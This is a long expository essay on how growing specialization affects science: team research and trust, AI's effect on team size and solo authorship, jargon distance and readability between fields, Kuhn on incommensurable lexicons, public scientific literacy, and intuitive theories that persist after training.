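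Hardwig saw three possible conclusions. Perhaps nobody knows the result, which seems absurd, since such results are among the best supported in science. Perhaps people can know something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to trust those who do. Or perhaps the group knows the result but no individual does.

Everybody relies on testimony, but Hardwig's example differs from ordinary cases because nobody in the chain, however far back one follows it, saw all of the research. When people learn their date of birth from someone else, the information comes originally from somebody who was there and saw the whole event.

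Yang and colleagues count 2,932 authors on the 2012 paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s. The paper came from ATLAS, one of the two big experiments looking for the particle at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The evidence was that certain collisions happened slightly more often than physicists would expect without a Higgs boson. To judge it, an author would have to check how well the detector measures energy, whether the electronics kept the right collisions, how reliable the simulations of ordinary collisions were, and how the statisticians combined the results. Nobody could do all of that personally, so Hardwig is clearly right on this point.

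But the problem is smaller than the number of authors suggests. ATLAS lists its qualified members on its papers in alphabetical order, including many who helped build or run the detector but took no part in this analysis. Far fewer than 2,932 people would have to pool what they know to reconstruct the argument, and many particle physicists can follow it in outline.

ATLAS physicists also had a reason for confidence that didn't depend on trusting their colleagues. CMS, the other experiment, had its own detector and team, and found a particle at nearly the same mass. Even an ATLAS physicist who knew nothing about statistics could see that two separate teams were unlikely to make the same mistake. The experiments were not fully independent, because they used the same accelerator and some of the same simulation software. Still, these physicists seem to have known the result in Hardwig's second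 sense.

A five-author paper with a single statistician may be more worrying, because the other four can't check the statistics and often no second team will repeat the study. Jones's model assumes the smallest team that can cover the necessary knowledge. If each inventor knows a third of the circle, three can carry out the idea, but only one of them knows each third, so the others can't catch that person's errors. It would take six inventors to have two who understand each third.

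### Whether AI has changed team size

AI could make teams larger by letting a laboratory take on more work, or smaller by doing what junior colleagues used to do. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models both effects. A laboratory has one leader, whose judgment is in fixed supply, and members who carry out the work. As AI takes over more tasks, each project gets cheaper and the leader runs more of them, but each needs fewer people.

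With Fourie's benchmark values, in which AI does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, and assuming that AI could eventually do every task except the leader's, the model gives these figures:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Amount of work, relative to the start | Members employed, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 64 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

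Employment peaks when AI does about 93 percent of the tasks. The shape of the curve is more useful than the numbers, because it is hard to believe that a laboratory could do 64 times as much research under one leader. Laboratories could also hire more people by running more projects, with the same number of authors on each paper.

So far Fourie finds no effect of AI on team size. He followed 2,279 heads of research groups through 36,186 preprints (papers posted before peer review) and compared those whose work is mostly physical with those whose work AI could more easily do. Up to the end of 2025, the number of authors per paper had not changed detectably more in one group than in the other. The estimate is imprecise, and the test can't detect a change that affects both groups equally. Fourie also thinks it is too early to expect much, because the surge in AI coding agents came only in late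 December 2025, according to a survey of quantitative social scientists. He forecasts that team size in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science will peak around 2027 or 2028, provided that nearly everyone adopts the technology.

The decline in single-authored papers has recently reversed on arXiv, the main preprint repository for physics, mathematics and computer science. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) reports that their share of submissions fell from 20.6 percent in 2015 to 10.9 percent in 2024. It then rose to 17.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1 percent a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of arXiv's subject categories in 2025 and again in early 2026. The number of team papers also kept increasing, but more slowly than the number of solo papers.

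*Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) reports a similar turn across 23 of 26 fields but dates it to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That date doesn't fit the arXiv figures, in which the share of solo-authored papers fell in 2023 and fell faster in 2024. A turn in 2025 is also easier to connect with AI, because by then the tools could do much more of a coauthor's work.

Fourie's result doesn't rule this out. A rise in solo papers hardly changes the average number of authors, and he studied established group heads, while Matsui found the biggest change among people who publish little. Neither Alsudais nor Matsui shows that AI is the cause, and some of the new solo papers may have very little value. In October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

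Matsui found that researchers who had recently published alone stayed as close to their earlier collaborative work as other researchers did, and that their recent papers covered a 23 percent narrower range of subjects. Solo papers also shifted toward computational topics. If AI were lifting the burden of knowledge, one would expect people working alone to range more widely. The findings look more like researchers handing coding and data analysis to AI than mastering a neighbouring specialty.

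Relying on AI also raises Hardwig's problem in a new form. A scientist who lets an AI system run an analysis they couldn't do themselves depends on it much as the ATLAS physicists depended on their statisticians. But a human coauthor puts their name to the work and can answer for it, whereas readers of a solo paper may not know that its author relied on an AI system.

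## Whether scientific fields are becoming unreadable to one another

Researchers on a team that spans several fields can accept one another's results on trust, but someone first has to notice that another field has something they can use. That often means reading a paper from outside their own specialty.

"The dorsoventral regulatory gene cassette spätzle/Toll/cactus controls the potent antifungal response in Drosophila adults" is a 1996 paper in *Cell* that later formed part of the basis for Jules Hoffmann's Nobel Prize. A dictionary would help an economist with most of the unfamiliar words in the title (Drosophila is a fruit fly). Missing background is harder to fix. The genes were known for establishing which side of an embryo becomes the back and which the belly, and a reader who doesn't know that won't see why it was surprising to find them involved in fighting fungus in adult flies.

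A third obstacle is that fields may use the same word for different concepts. To molecular biologists, a "gene" is usually a stretch of DNA that cells use to make a product, while some evolutionary theorists use the word for any stretch that survives long enough for natural selection to act on it. Readers who know only one meaning may not realize they have misunderstood. Researchers have mostly measured the first obstacle, because words are easy to count.

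### Jargon distance

*Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) measured how far apart the vocabularies of two fields are. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a writer and a reader from different fields. Each field has a codebook that turns words into strings of 0s and 1s, with the shortest strings for the words the field uses most. A message is therefore shortest in the writer's own field's code. The more it lengthens in the reader's code, the further apart the fields are.

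Suppose geneticists and ecologists use only three words. Geneticists use "allele" half the time and "habitat" and "sample" a quarter of the time each. Ecologists use "habitat" half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The most efficient binary code gives a word with frequency p a string of −log₂ p digits, so a word used half the time gets one digit and a word used a quarter of the time gets two.

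| Word | How often geneticists use it | Digits in the genetics code | Digits in the ecology code |
|---|---|---|---|
| allele | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| habitat | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| sample | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| Average for a geneticist's text | | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The efficiency of communication from field i to field j is the ratio of the two averages:

E = (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ) / (−Σ pᵢ log₂ pⱼ)

where pᵢ and pⱼ are a word's frequencies in the writer's and the reader's field, and the sums run over all words. Here E is 1.5/1.75, or 0.86. Yang, Lee and colleagues call this ratio the jargon distance, which is confusing because it rises as communication gets easier. It is clearer to use 1 − E as the distance, here 0.14. Two fields with identical word frequencies would be at distance 0.

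The distance between two fields can depend on which field the writer comes from. If ecologists used "allele" only one time in sixteen, and used "sample" more to make up the difference, the distance from genetics to ecology would rise to 0.41, while the distance from ecology to genetics would be 0.34. The first distance would be larger because geneticists would often use a word that ecologists hardly expect, while ecologists would mostly use words that geneticists know fairly well.

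Words that are rare in the reader's field therefore have a large effect on the distance. A word the reader's field never uses would make the message infinitely long in the reader's code. E would then be 0 and the distance 1, its maximum, however similar the fields were otherwise, so anyone who applies the formula to real texts has to assign such words some small frequency. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (2017) avoids this difficulty by proposing a measure that compares the squares of word frequencies, which gives rare words little weight, and always lies between 0 and 1. But rare words are the ones outsiders struggle with, so the older measure seems closer to the experience of reading.

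Vilhena and colleagues compared the language of scientific fields using the full text of papers in JSTOR, a digital library of journals. They grouped papers into fields by following citations and counted the phrases each field used. They then drew a relief map, with fields that cite each other close together and differences in language as the terrain between them. Communication generally gets less efficient as citation distance grows, but the rate varies across the map. Jargon fragments the ecological sciences, while the social sciences are relatively well integrated.

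A measure that counts phrases may understate the gap between fields such as economics and anthropology, because social scientists may use the same phrases to mean different things. *Words as Gatekeepers* (2022) measured vocabulary and meaning separately, scoring how strongly each word is associated with a field and how strongly each *sense* of a common word is. Biology stood out for its distinctive words. But the study found no significant correlation between how distinctive a subfield's words were and how distinctive its senses were, so a field whose vocabulary looks easy to read may still use many common words in unfamiliar senses.

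Reading a paper also means reading its figures. Yang, Lee and colleagues sorted 5 million figures from arXiv by appearance and found that fields whose figures look different also tend to use different words, though the correlation was only 0.53. Computational linguistics papers, for example, look quite different from other computer science papers because they contain far more tables.

None of this shows that fields are drifting apart. A map made from one body of papers can show that ecologists have trouble reading one another, but not whether earlier generations of ecologists had less trouble.

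### A century of harder prose

Evidence about change comes mostly from cruder measures applied over longer periods. In *The growing inaccessibility of science*, Donald Hayes (1992) compared the vocabulary of scientific journals with that of newspapers and found that the journals' words had become harder over the twentieth century. The biggest increases were in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. This is the most relevant of the older findings because scientists are supposed to use those journals to read outside their field. Part of the increase, however, came from the journals publishing more technical research reports and less general discussion.

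Plavén-Sigray and colleagues (2017), in *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, used 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals, published between 1881 and 2015. One of their measures was the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A higher score means easier text. An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12, which is already very hard to read. At 2.2 syllables per word, the score falls to about −5. Scores fell steadily, and by 2015 more than a fifth of abstracts scored below zero.

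A readability formula that counts syllables doesn't measure whether readers know the words or have the background to understand the paper. It rates "quark," which has one syllable, as easier than "university," which has five. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues also used a measure that checks words against a list of common ones. This partly accounts for whether readers know the words, but not for whether they have the background.

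This result is also hard to use as evidence that fields are becoming unreadable to one another, because Plavén-Sigray and colleagues attribute the trend to general scientific jargon, words like "robust" and "underlying" that scientists in every field use. Such words put off the public, but a chemist and a psychologist both know them. Readability could therefore have declined a lot without making papers any harder for specialists in other fields to read.

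Acronyms are a better sign that fields are becoming harder for one another to read. Barnett and Doubleday (2020), in *The growth of acronyms in the scientific literature*, searched more than 24 million titles and 18 million abstracts published between 1950 and 2019. In abstracts, acronyms rose from about 0.4 per 100 words in the 1950s to 4.1 in 2019. Of more than a million different acronyms, 79 percent appeared fewer than ten times. Acronyms that rare don't help colleagues in the same field either, so much of this is probably bad writing that scientists could give up without losing anything.

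Other jargon is harder to give up because it helps the people who use it. It's short and exact, and Reagans, Burt and Liu point out in *Jargonization, Language Development, and Team Performance* that it can also strengthen a group by reminding members that they belong to it. But it disadvantages outsiders. In *Specialized terminology limits the reach of new scientific knowledge*, Martínez and Mammola studied cave research, which draws on many disciplines, and found that papers with more jargon in their titles and abstracts were cited less.

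### What language models have done to the prose

Since 2023, many scientists have used language models to help with their writing. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common. They estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5 percent of the abstracts from 2024. Most of these words were stylistic, such as "delves", rather than technical, so the change hardly affects whether a geologist can follow a paper on immunology.

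*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) reports that complex language has become a less reliable sign of good work, and that scientists who use these models draw on a more diverse literature. The second finding is more relevant here, because a model that explains an unfamiliar paper on request could make it easier to understand even if authors never write more plainly. It would help most with vocabulary and somewhat less with background knowledge, which the reader still has to learn.

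### When plain words cost precision

*The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) presents a model in which scientists have a good reason not to write more plainly, even if technical language keeps readers away, and in which this reason gets stronger as knowledge accumulates.

In the model, a scientist has a new idea that people in many fields could use. The fields lie along a line, with the scientist's own at distance 0 and the most remote at distance 1. The share of people in a field who understand the idea well enough to use it is

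Γ(i) = ζ − λ × k^ψ × a^(−φ) × i − η × k × a

Here *i* is the field's distance and *k* is the depth of the knowledge behind the idea. The scientist chooses *a*, how accessible the wording is. The other letters are positive constants, and *ζ* (zeta) is the share of people who would understand a self-evident idea.

The first subtraction is the loss of distant readers, which is greater for deeper ideas. Plainer wording reduces this loss, an effect Berkes and Gaetani call bridging. The second subtraction is dilution, the loss of precision when wording gets plainer. It affects readers at every distance, including the scientist's closest colleagues.

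Both effects grow with depth, and the constant ψ determines which grows faster. If ψ is less than 1, depth increases the loss from dilution faster than the benefit of bridging. This example uses ψ = 0.5, ζ = 1, λ = 0.15, η = 0.1 and φ = 1, values chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The simple idea has k = 1 and the deep one k = 4, while technical wording has a = 0.5 and plain wording a = 1.

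| Idea and wording | Understand it in the home field | Understand it in the most distant field | Average over all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple idea, technical wording | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Simple idea, plain wording | 90% | 75% | 82.5% |
| Deep idea, technical wording | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Deep idea, plain wording | 60% | 30% | 45% |

For the simple idea, plain wording loses 5 points in every field through dilution and gains 15 in the most distant field through bridging. For the deep idea, the loss quadruples to 20 points while the gain only doubles to 30. A scientist who wants as many users as possible should therefore explain the simple idea plainly and the deep one technically.

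Scientists also care more about some readers than others, since the people who decide on their jobs and grants mostly work in or near their own field. The model includes this "own-field bias" by giving distant readers less weight. In the example, if the readers a scientist cares about are on average less than a third of the way along the line, technical wording benefits the scientist even for the simple idea. Society loses because fewer people use the idea.

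The model predicts that plainer wording spreads an idea to more distant fields, that deeper ideas spread less widely, and that, if ψ is below 1, scientists describe deeper ideas in less accessible language. Only the first two predictions test the model, because if scientists turned out to describe deeper ideas more plainly, Berkes and Gaetani could conclude that ψ was above 1 and keep the model.

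Berkes and Gaetani also put the mechanism into a model of economic growth. As ideas get deeper and spread less, growth slows, even though scientists still produce ideas at the same rate relative to existing knowledge. Growth doesn't slow to zero, because they assume that depth approaches a ceiling, the deepest ideas humans can reach. Jones's growth equation has no such ceiling.

### How far new biomedical ideas travel

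To test the predictions, Berkes and Gaetani searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, for medical terms that first appeared in abstracts between 1980 and 2009, such as "leptin" and "exome sequencing". They treated each term as a new idea and compared the papers that used it within a year of its first appearance with all those that used it within ten years. The sample includes 42,470 terms.

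They measured how common an idea's language was by the share of words in its early abstracts that appeared in at least one in a thousand other abstracts that year. To measure breadth of adoption, they had an AI model map abstracts by similarity, much as Hao and colleagues did with papers, and took the typical distance on that map between early papers and adopters. They could not observe depth, so they estimated it from how concentrated the early authors' previous papers were in a few fields.

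| Measure | Change from 1980 to 2009 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Specialization of the early authors | +0.04 | 0.11 |
| Share of common words | −4 percentage points | 8.8 points |
| Distance between early papers and adopters | −0.06 | 0.126 |

The people who introduced new ideas were more specialized, their language was less accessible, and their ideas were adopted in work more similar to their own. Biomedical papers in general had not become more alike. When Berkes and Gaetani replaced each idea's real adopters with random papers from the same year and subject, the distance between the original work and these papers rose slightly over time.

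The fall in common words doesn't necessarily mean that any one field's papers got harder for its own members. If biomedicine split into more specialties, each with its own terms, fewer words would be common across the whole even if nobody changed how they wrote. Either way, an outsider would meet more unfamiliar words, so the fall in common words is better evidence about the gap between specialists than the readability scores are.

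The predictions hold, though some of the relationships are weak. Ideas expressed in more common words spread further. Language that is one standard deviation more accessible is associated with 0.19 standard deviations more breadth, or about 0.12 when comparing only ideas from the same year and subject. More specialized authors used less accessible language, but this relationship is about a third as strong, and it shrinks by more than half when comparing within the same year and subject.

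These relationships are too weak to explain most of the narrowing. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a 4-point fall in common words would reduce breadth by about 0.01, out of a total fall of 0.06. Adding the rise in specialization brings the explained share to roughly a fifth. Both measures are crude, which probably makes the relationships look weaker than they are, but something else may well be keeping ideas from spreading to other fields. Perhaps more of the newer ideas are useful to fewer people.

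Berkes and Gaetani followed the same idea into different fields, so their result can't be due to some ideas being better or more general than others. For each field, they calculated how many of the words in the idea's early abstracts were common in that field. Ideas were more likely to enter fields where more of these words were common. One standard deviation more familiarity with the words raised by more than 5 percentage points the chance that at least one paper in the field would use the idea.

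The result could still be due to subject matter. Immunologists know the words in a paper about fly immunity because they study immunity, and they would probably be interested in the paper however it was written. Berkes and Gaetani adjust for subject, but only in broad categories such as "digestive system". Unfamiliar words and missing background usually occur together, and counting words can't separate their effects.

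The depth measure has a similar problem, because Berkes and Gaetani borrow from Jones the idea that deeper knowledge makes scientists specialize, and measure depth by specialization. That is reasonable for their purposes, but it means the study can't confirm that knowledge has become deeper. It does add to the evidence that scientists became more specialized before 2010.

Rewriting would be a cleaner test, because it changes the words without changing the idea. Berkes and Gaetani show that it's possible by asking a chatbot to put the abstract of the fruit fly paper into plainer language, which raised the share of common words from 77.9 to 92.7 percent. Nobody then checked whether scientists in other fields understood the new version better, or whether fly geneticists found it less useful.

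The rewritten abstract also shows that the measure of breadth has a weakness, which is its sensitivity to wording. The rewrite was 0.196 away from the original, although both describe the same research. A paper by other scientists on the same narrow topic was 0.334 away. Berkes and Gaetani rightly take this as reassurance that wording matters less than content, but 0.196 is more than three times the whole decline since 1980. If adopters increasingly repeat an idea's technical vocabulary, their papers could look closer to the original without coming from closer fields.

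### Kuhn's species

According to Thomas Kuhn, a reader who had looked up every word and learned the background could still find something they could not put into their own field's language.

Thomas Kuhn gave an example in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Someone asked a physicist and a chemist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases. The physicist said no, because it doesn't have a molecular spectrum, the pattern of light that molecules absorb and emit. Neither was wrong, and both knew the terms, but they used different criteria for what counts as a molecule.

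In his later work, especially *The Road Since Structure* (1991), Kuhn made this part of a general account of specialization. A scientific revolution often leaves more specialties than there were before, so the history of science looks like an evolutionary tree. Kuhn compared specialties to species, which stay separate because they can't interbreed. Specialties are kept apart by their "lexicons", sets of interdependent terms that members learn together. These terms can't be translated one at a time into another field's lexicon, because the other field divides things into categories that are incompatible with them.

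Kuhn saw a benefit as well as a loss in fields developing separate lexicons. A lexicon that suits a narrow set of problems is a better tool for solving them, and he came to believe that specialization, with the limits it puts on communication, was unavoidable. If he was right, better writing can only partly make fields readable to one another.

One objection is that the helium story undermines its own point, since a few sentences of ordinary English were enough to explain how the two scientists differed. The philosopher Donald Davidson made a general version of this argument in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). If we can describe how two ways of thinking differ, we have understood both in one language, and it's hard to see what is supposed to be untranslatable.

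Kuhn answered that learning a language is different from translating it. An English speaker can learn what a French word means, and explain it at length, without finding an English word that has the same meaning. This seems right, but it also weakens the claim, because if outsiders can learn a field's lexicon, the barrier between fields is a matter of time and effort, which is what economists mean by the burden of knowledge. Kuhn adds that learning a lexicon takes more effort than learning a list of new words, because the learner has to acquire the connected terms together.

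The historian Peter Galison raised a different objection in *Image and Logic* (1997), a study of twentieth-century physics. Theorists, experimenters and instrument builders often meant different things by the same terms, yet they worked together successfully. Galison compares them to peoples with no common language who develop a simplified one for trade, which may eventually grow into a full language. The traders don't need to agree on what the goods ultimately are. On this view, researchers in neighboring fields can cooperate closely even if their work is largely unreadable to one another.

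The comparison with species is also strained, because specialties merge far more readily than species do. Kuhn himself mentions physical chemistry and molecular biology, which formed where older fields overlapped. New fields like these bring the older ones closer together, at least for people who know the new one, but they also add another lexicon. Whether science as a whole becomes more or less divided depends on how often each effect occurs, and Kuhn gave examples without counting them.

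### Do citations show that fields still read each other?

Over the long run, scientists seem to cite other fields more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fields were becoming unreadable to one another. *Is Science Becoming More Interdisciplinary?* (Porter and Rafols, 2009) compared papers from 1975 and 2005 in six fields and found that the number of disciplines a paper cited had grown by about half. *Shorter distances between papers over time* (Varga, 2019) found that the chains of citations linking papers had become shorter, partly because papers cite other fields more.

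The first of these results is less impressive than it seems, because the number of references per paper also grew by about half. The number of disciplines cited rose roughly in proportion. Porter and Rafols also calculated an index that accounts for how far apart the cited disciplines are, and it rose by only about 5 percent. Most of the new citations went to neighboring fields. Even that modest trend may have stopped more recently. Nee and colleagues found that the share of references outside a paper's own field was about the same in 2022 as in 2010, though a finer measure of the breadth of cited knowledge may have risen slightly.

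Papers can cite more widely while new biomedical ideas spread less widely, because a citation to another field can be to something old and famous. Varga's other explanation for the shorter chains is that scientists increasingly cite highly cited papers. If biologists, economists and engineers all cite the same statistical method, their fields become better connected by citation, but a new idea from any one of them may still go unnoticed in the other two.

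A citation also doesn't show that the person citing a paper understood it, or even read it. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2003) examined misprints that recurred in references to the same paper, since someone who repeats a wrong page number has probably copied the reference from another paper's list. It estimated that only about a fifth of those who cite a paper have read the original. The estimate is rough, because a person can read a paper and still copy the reference from elsewhere. Copying should be more tempting, though, when the original is in an unfamiliar language.

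Scientists who do read the other field's paper may need only a small part of it. Someone can use a statistical test correctly if they know when it applies and what to type, even if they can't follow the proof. Berkes and Gaetani count this as comprehension, since they ask only whether a person understands an idea well enough to apply it. By that standard, cross-field citations are decent evidence that methods and tools still spread between fields. They are much weaker evidence that a scientist could read the other field's latest papers and judge which ones to believe. As teams have grown, a citation to another field may also increasingly mean only that one coauthor came from that field.

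## What the public understands and how intuition survives training

Scientists reading outside their own field are laypeople too, though better educated than most. The gap between the public and specialists could grow because the public knows less science than it used to, or because specialists are learning new things faster, even if the public knows as much as before or more. Surveys can at least test whether the public knows less.

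### Four decades of quizzes

The political scientist Jon Miller has run one of the longest survey series, on what he calls "civic scientific literacy". In *Civic Scientific Literacy in the United States in 2016* (2016), Miller argues that democracies need many citizens who have it. His surveys aim to measure how many American adults could easily follow a science article in the *New York Times* or a documentary on public television. Respondents explain in their own words what a molecule or DNA is, for example, and say how they would test whether a drug works. The Center for Political Studies' *Americans Are Smart About Science* (2019) reports that the share who qualified as scientifically literate rose from about 10 percent over thirty years. By recent counts it is about one in three.

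The measured level of scientific literacy depends on where Miller sets the cutoff. Education Week (1989) reported that fewer than 6 percent of Americans were scientifically literate, but the figure now usually given for that time is 10 percent, probably because the scoring changed. The trend is more informative, and it was already slightly upward. In the same report, 12 percent of Americans had a minimal grasp of how science works, such as knowing that astrology isn't scientific, up from 9 percent in 1979.

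The US National Science Foundation has used a simpler test since around the same time. Its surveys include questions such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms, whether antibiotics kill viruses, and whether the continents have been moving for millions of years. The share of questions Americans answer correctly has stayed at roughly 60 percent since the early 1990s.

One series tripled while the other stayed flat, probably because the tests measure different things. More Americans now go to college and take science courses there, which may help them explain what a molecule is without making them much better at true-or-false questions from school. A small rise in average knowledge can move many people across a threshold, but probably not this many. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 10 to 33 percent above a fixed line requires the average to rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations,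 and any decent quiz should detect a rise that large.

One of the foundation's quiz items is whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. The Genetic Literacy Project's *More than 50% of Americans accept the science of evolution* (2021) describes a study of surveys going back to 1985. Americans were evenly split until 2010. By 2016 a majority agreed, and in 2019 54 percent did. Among religious fundamentalists, agreement rose from 8 percent in 1988 to 32 percent in 2019.

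However, this question partly measures belief. In 2012 the foundation's survey added the words "according to the theory of evolution" for some respondents. About 72 percent of them called the statement true, compared with 48 percent of those given the usual wording. So around a quarter of Americans seem to have known the theory but rejected it.

The newest large surveys are mostly about attitudes. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,111 American adults in October 2025 about their trust in scientists and science's role in society. Pew has also run knowledge quizzes, but the questions changed, so the scores can't be compared over time. The National Science Foundation found that in 2022, 88 percent of adults thought research that advances the frontiers of knowledge deserved federal support. Few of them could follow that research, and their support for it doesn't show whether they know more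 or less science than before.

None of these series shows the public falling back. If the gap has widened, the cause must be that the frontier moved.

### Why rising scores don't close the gap

Suppose a quiz samples 100 facts from school science. The average adult knows 60 of them and nothing else, while specialists together know 1,000 facts. Forty years later, the average adult knows 90 and specialists together know 3,000.

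| | At the start | Forty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult's quiz score | 60% | 90% |
| Share of specialists' knowledge that the adult has | 6% | 3% |
| Facts that only specialists know | 940 | 2,910 |

The numbers are invented, and knowledge doesn't really come in countable facts, but they show how quiz scores could rise sharply while the gap tripled. Quiz questions also mostly cover things specialists settled long ago. Someone who knows that electrons are smaller than atoms has caught up with the physics of about 1900, but we can't tell from this how far they are from the physics of today.

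Miller's standard changes a little because newspapers report new discoveries. But journalists leave out whatever they think readers won't follow, so a reader can keep up with the *Times* even as the research behind its articles becomes harder to understand.

In 2014, Pew compared the views of scientists and the public directly. It found that 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. This is a gap in opinion, though, and someone can agree with scientists about modified crops without knowing what a gene is.

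A more useful measure might be the delay between specialists establishing something and it becoming common knowledge. The delay was short for continental drift, which most geologists rejected in the 1950s and most Americans now accept. Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, but a majority of Americans did not accept evolution until 2016. Religion explains much of that delay. If the delay were getting longer for typical discoveries, that would be good evidence that the gap is widening. None of the three survey programmes tracks this delay or measures the gap in any other way.

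### What people believe before anyone teaches them

Quizzes also count a wrong answer as a missing fact, when people often have a different explanation. These untaught explanations are the intuitive theories mentioned at the start, and one of the best studied is about motion. When you push a box across the floor, it stops soon after you stop pushing. From many experiences like this, people conclude that a moving object carries an internal force, or "impetus", which keeps it moving until the force runs out. In Newton's physics, an object needs no force to keep moving. The box stops because of friction, and without friction it would keep sliding at the same speed.

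Another intuitive theory is that each species has an essence, a hidden nature that makes a tiger a tiger. This makes the differences between individual tigers seem unimportant. If the climate gets colder, someone who thinks this way will expect tigers as a group to grow thicker fur because they need it. In Darwin's theory, species adapt because individuals differ. Some tigers happen to be born with thicker fur, more of them survive to breed, and thick fur becomes common even though no tiger's fur changed in response to a need.

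Learning Darwin's theory therefore requires learners to revise their concepts, not just add a fact about tigers. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, distinguish this conceptual change from "enrichment", such as learning the habits of an unfamiliar animal. Psychologists long assumed that conceptual change replaced the old theory, and Shtulman and Valcarcel investigated whether the old theory survived.

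### Slow answers to easy questions

They gave students 200 statements to judge true or false as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy. The statements covered five concepts in each of ten domains, with four statements per concept. These are the four on what counts as matter:

| | True in science | False in science |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition gives the same answer | Rocks are composed of matter | Numbers are composed of matter |
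| Intuition gives the opposite answer | Air is composed of matter | Fire is composed of matter |

If science had replaced intuition, students should be about as quick and accurate with the bottom row as with the top. If the old theory survives, they first have to overrule it. The 2011 paper, an early conference version with 65 students, found lower accuracy on the counterintuitive statements in all ten domains and slower answers in all ten, though two of the delays were not statistically significant. The results for six of the domains were:

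| Domain | Correct, intuitive statements | Correct, counterintuitive statements | Extra time for counterintuitive statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 seconds |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 seconds |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 seconds |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 seconds |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 seconds |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 seconds |

Guessing would get half the items right, so judging by their scores on evolution and mechanics, many students had probably never learned the scientific theory. Those results can't show that an old theory survives learning a new one. The results for fractions and physiology are more convincing, because students mostly knew the answers but were still slow, even when Shtulman and Valcarcel counted only correct responses.

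They also report that conflict was worse for theories people give up later in life, such as those about motion. The accuracy figures support this, but the response delays don't. By the paper's figures for each domain, the average delay was 0.30 seconds for theories given up late and 0.38 seconds for those given up early, although the text gives a longer delay for the late group.

The full study appeared in 2012. According to Occidental College's *Science fact or fiction*, Shtulman concluded that scientific knowledge masks people's first intuitions instead of replacing them. The sample was 150 students, according to Scientific American. They had taken about three college science courses each, and the conflict between intuition and scientific knowledge appeared for 86 percent of the 50 concepts.

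Evidence from Alzheimer's patients supports the same conclusion. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) describes experiments in which patients with plenty of time to answer judged that the sun and the wind were alive and that flowers and trees were not, much as young children do. The same patients performed normally on equally demanding questions about physical objects. They must have retained their childhood ideas about life to return to them after sixty or seventy years.

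### Professional scientists

Students may not have studied enough, so Shtulman and Harrington repeated the test with 104 students and 48 older adults with an average age of 65. The older group included 11 humanities professors and 10 science professors.

| Older adults | Accuracy lost on counterintuitive statements | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Non-professors | 20 points | 0.72 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 points | 0.82 seconds |
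| Science professors | 9 points | 0.46 seconds |

Scientists made fewer mistakes of every kind, and intuition reduced their accuracy less. Shtulman and Harrington say the scientists' delay was comparable to everyone else's because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but the study included only ten scientists, too few to make a significant difference likely. Their delay was about 40 percent shorter than the average for the others, and a larger study might well find that training reduces it. The result does show that decades in science had not eliminated the delay.

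Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested a different intuition, that things in nature exist for a purpose. They asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations such as "moss forms around rocks in order to stop soil erosion". Physical scientists reject such explanations when they have time to think, but they accepted more of them when rushed. The Psychologist reports that humanities academics also accepted more under time pressure. The humanities academics accepted fewer than college students did, but no more than the physical scientists did. A scientific career seems to help no more on this task than any other long education.

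I find these purpose statements somewhat less persuasive than Shtulman's. Moss may well reduce erosion, so someone reading fast could approve the sentence because its parts are true and miss that "in order to" makes it false. Still, this would not explain why people accept purposes so easily.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out another weakness in both studies, which is that most of the scientists were answering questions outside their specialty. A string theorist may think about moss no more often than an accountant does. Even the Yale biology professors in an earlier experiment, who were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals as alive, may have spent their careers studying the chemistry inside cells.

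In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) ran the best test so far of scientists in their own field. They gave 25 people with physics doctorates, most of them professors, 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology while a scanner recorded their brain activity.

| Subject | Correct, intuitive statements | Correct, counterintuitive statements | Extra time |
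|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% | 80.6% | 0.64 seconds |
| Biology | 89.6% | 76.4% | 0.27 seconds |

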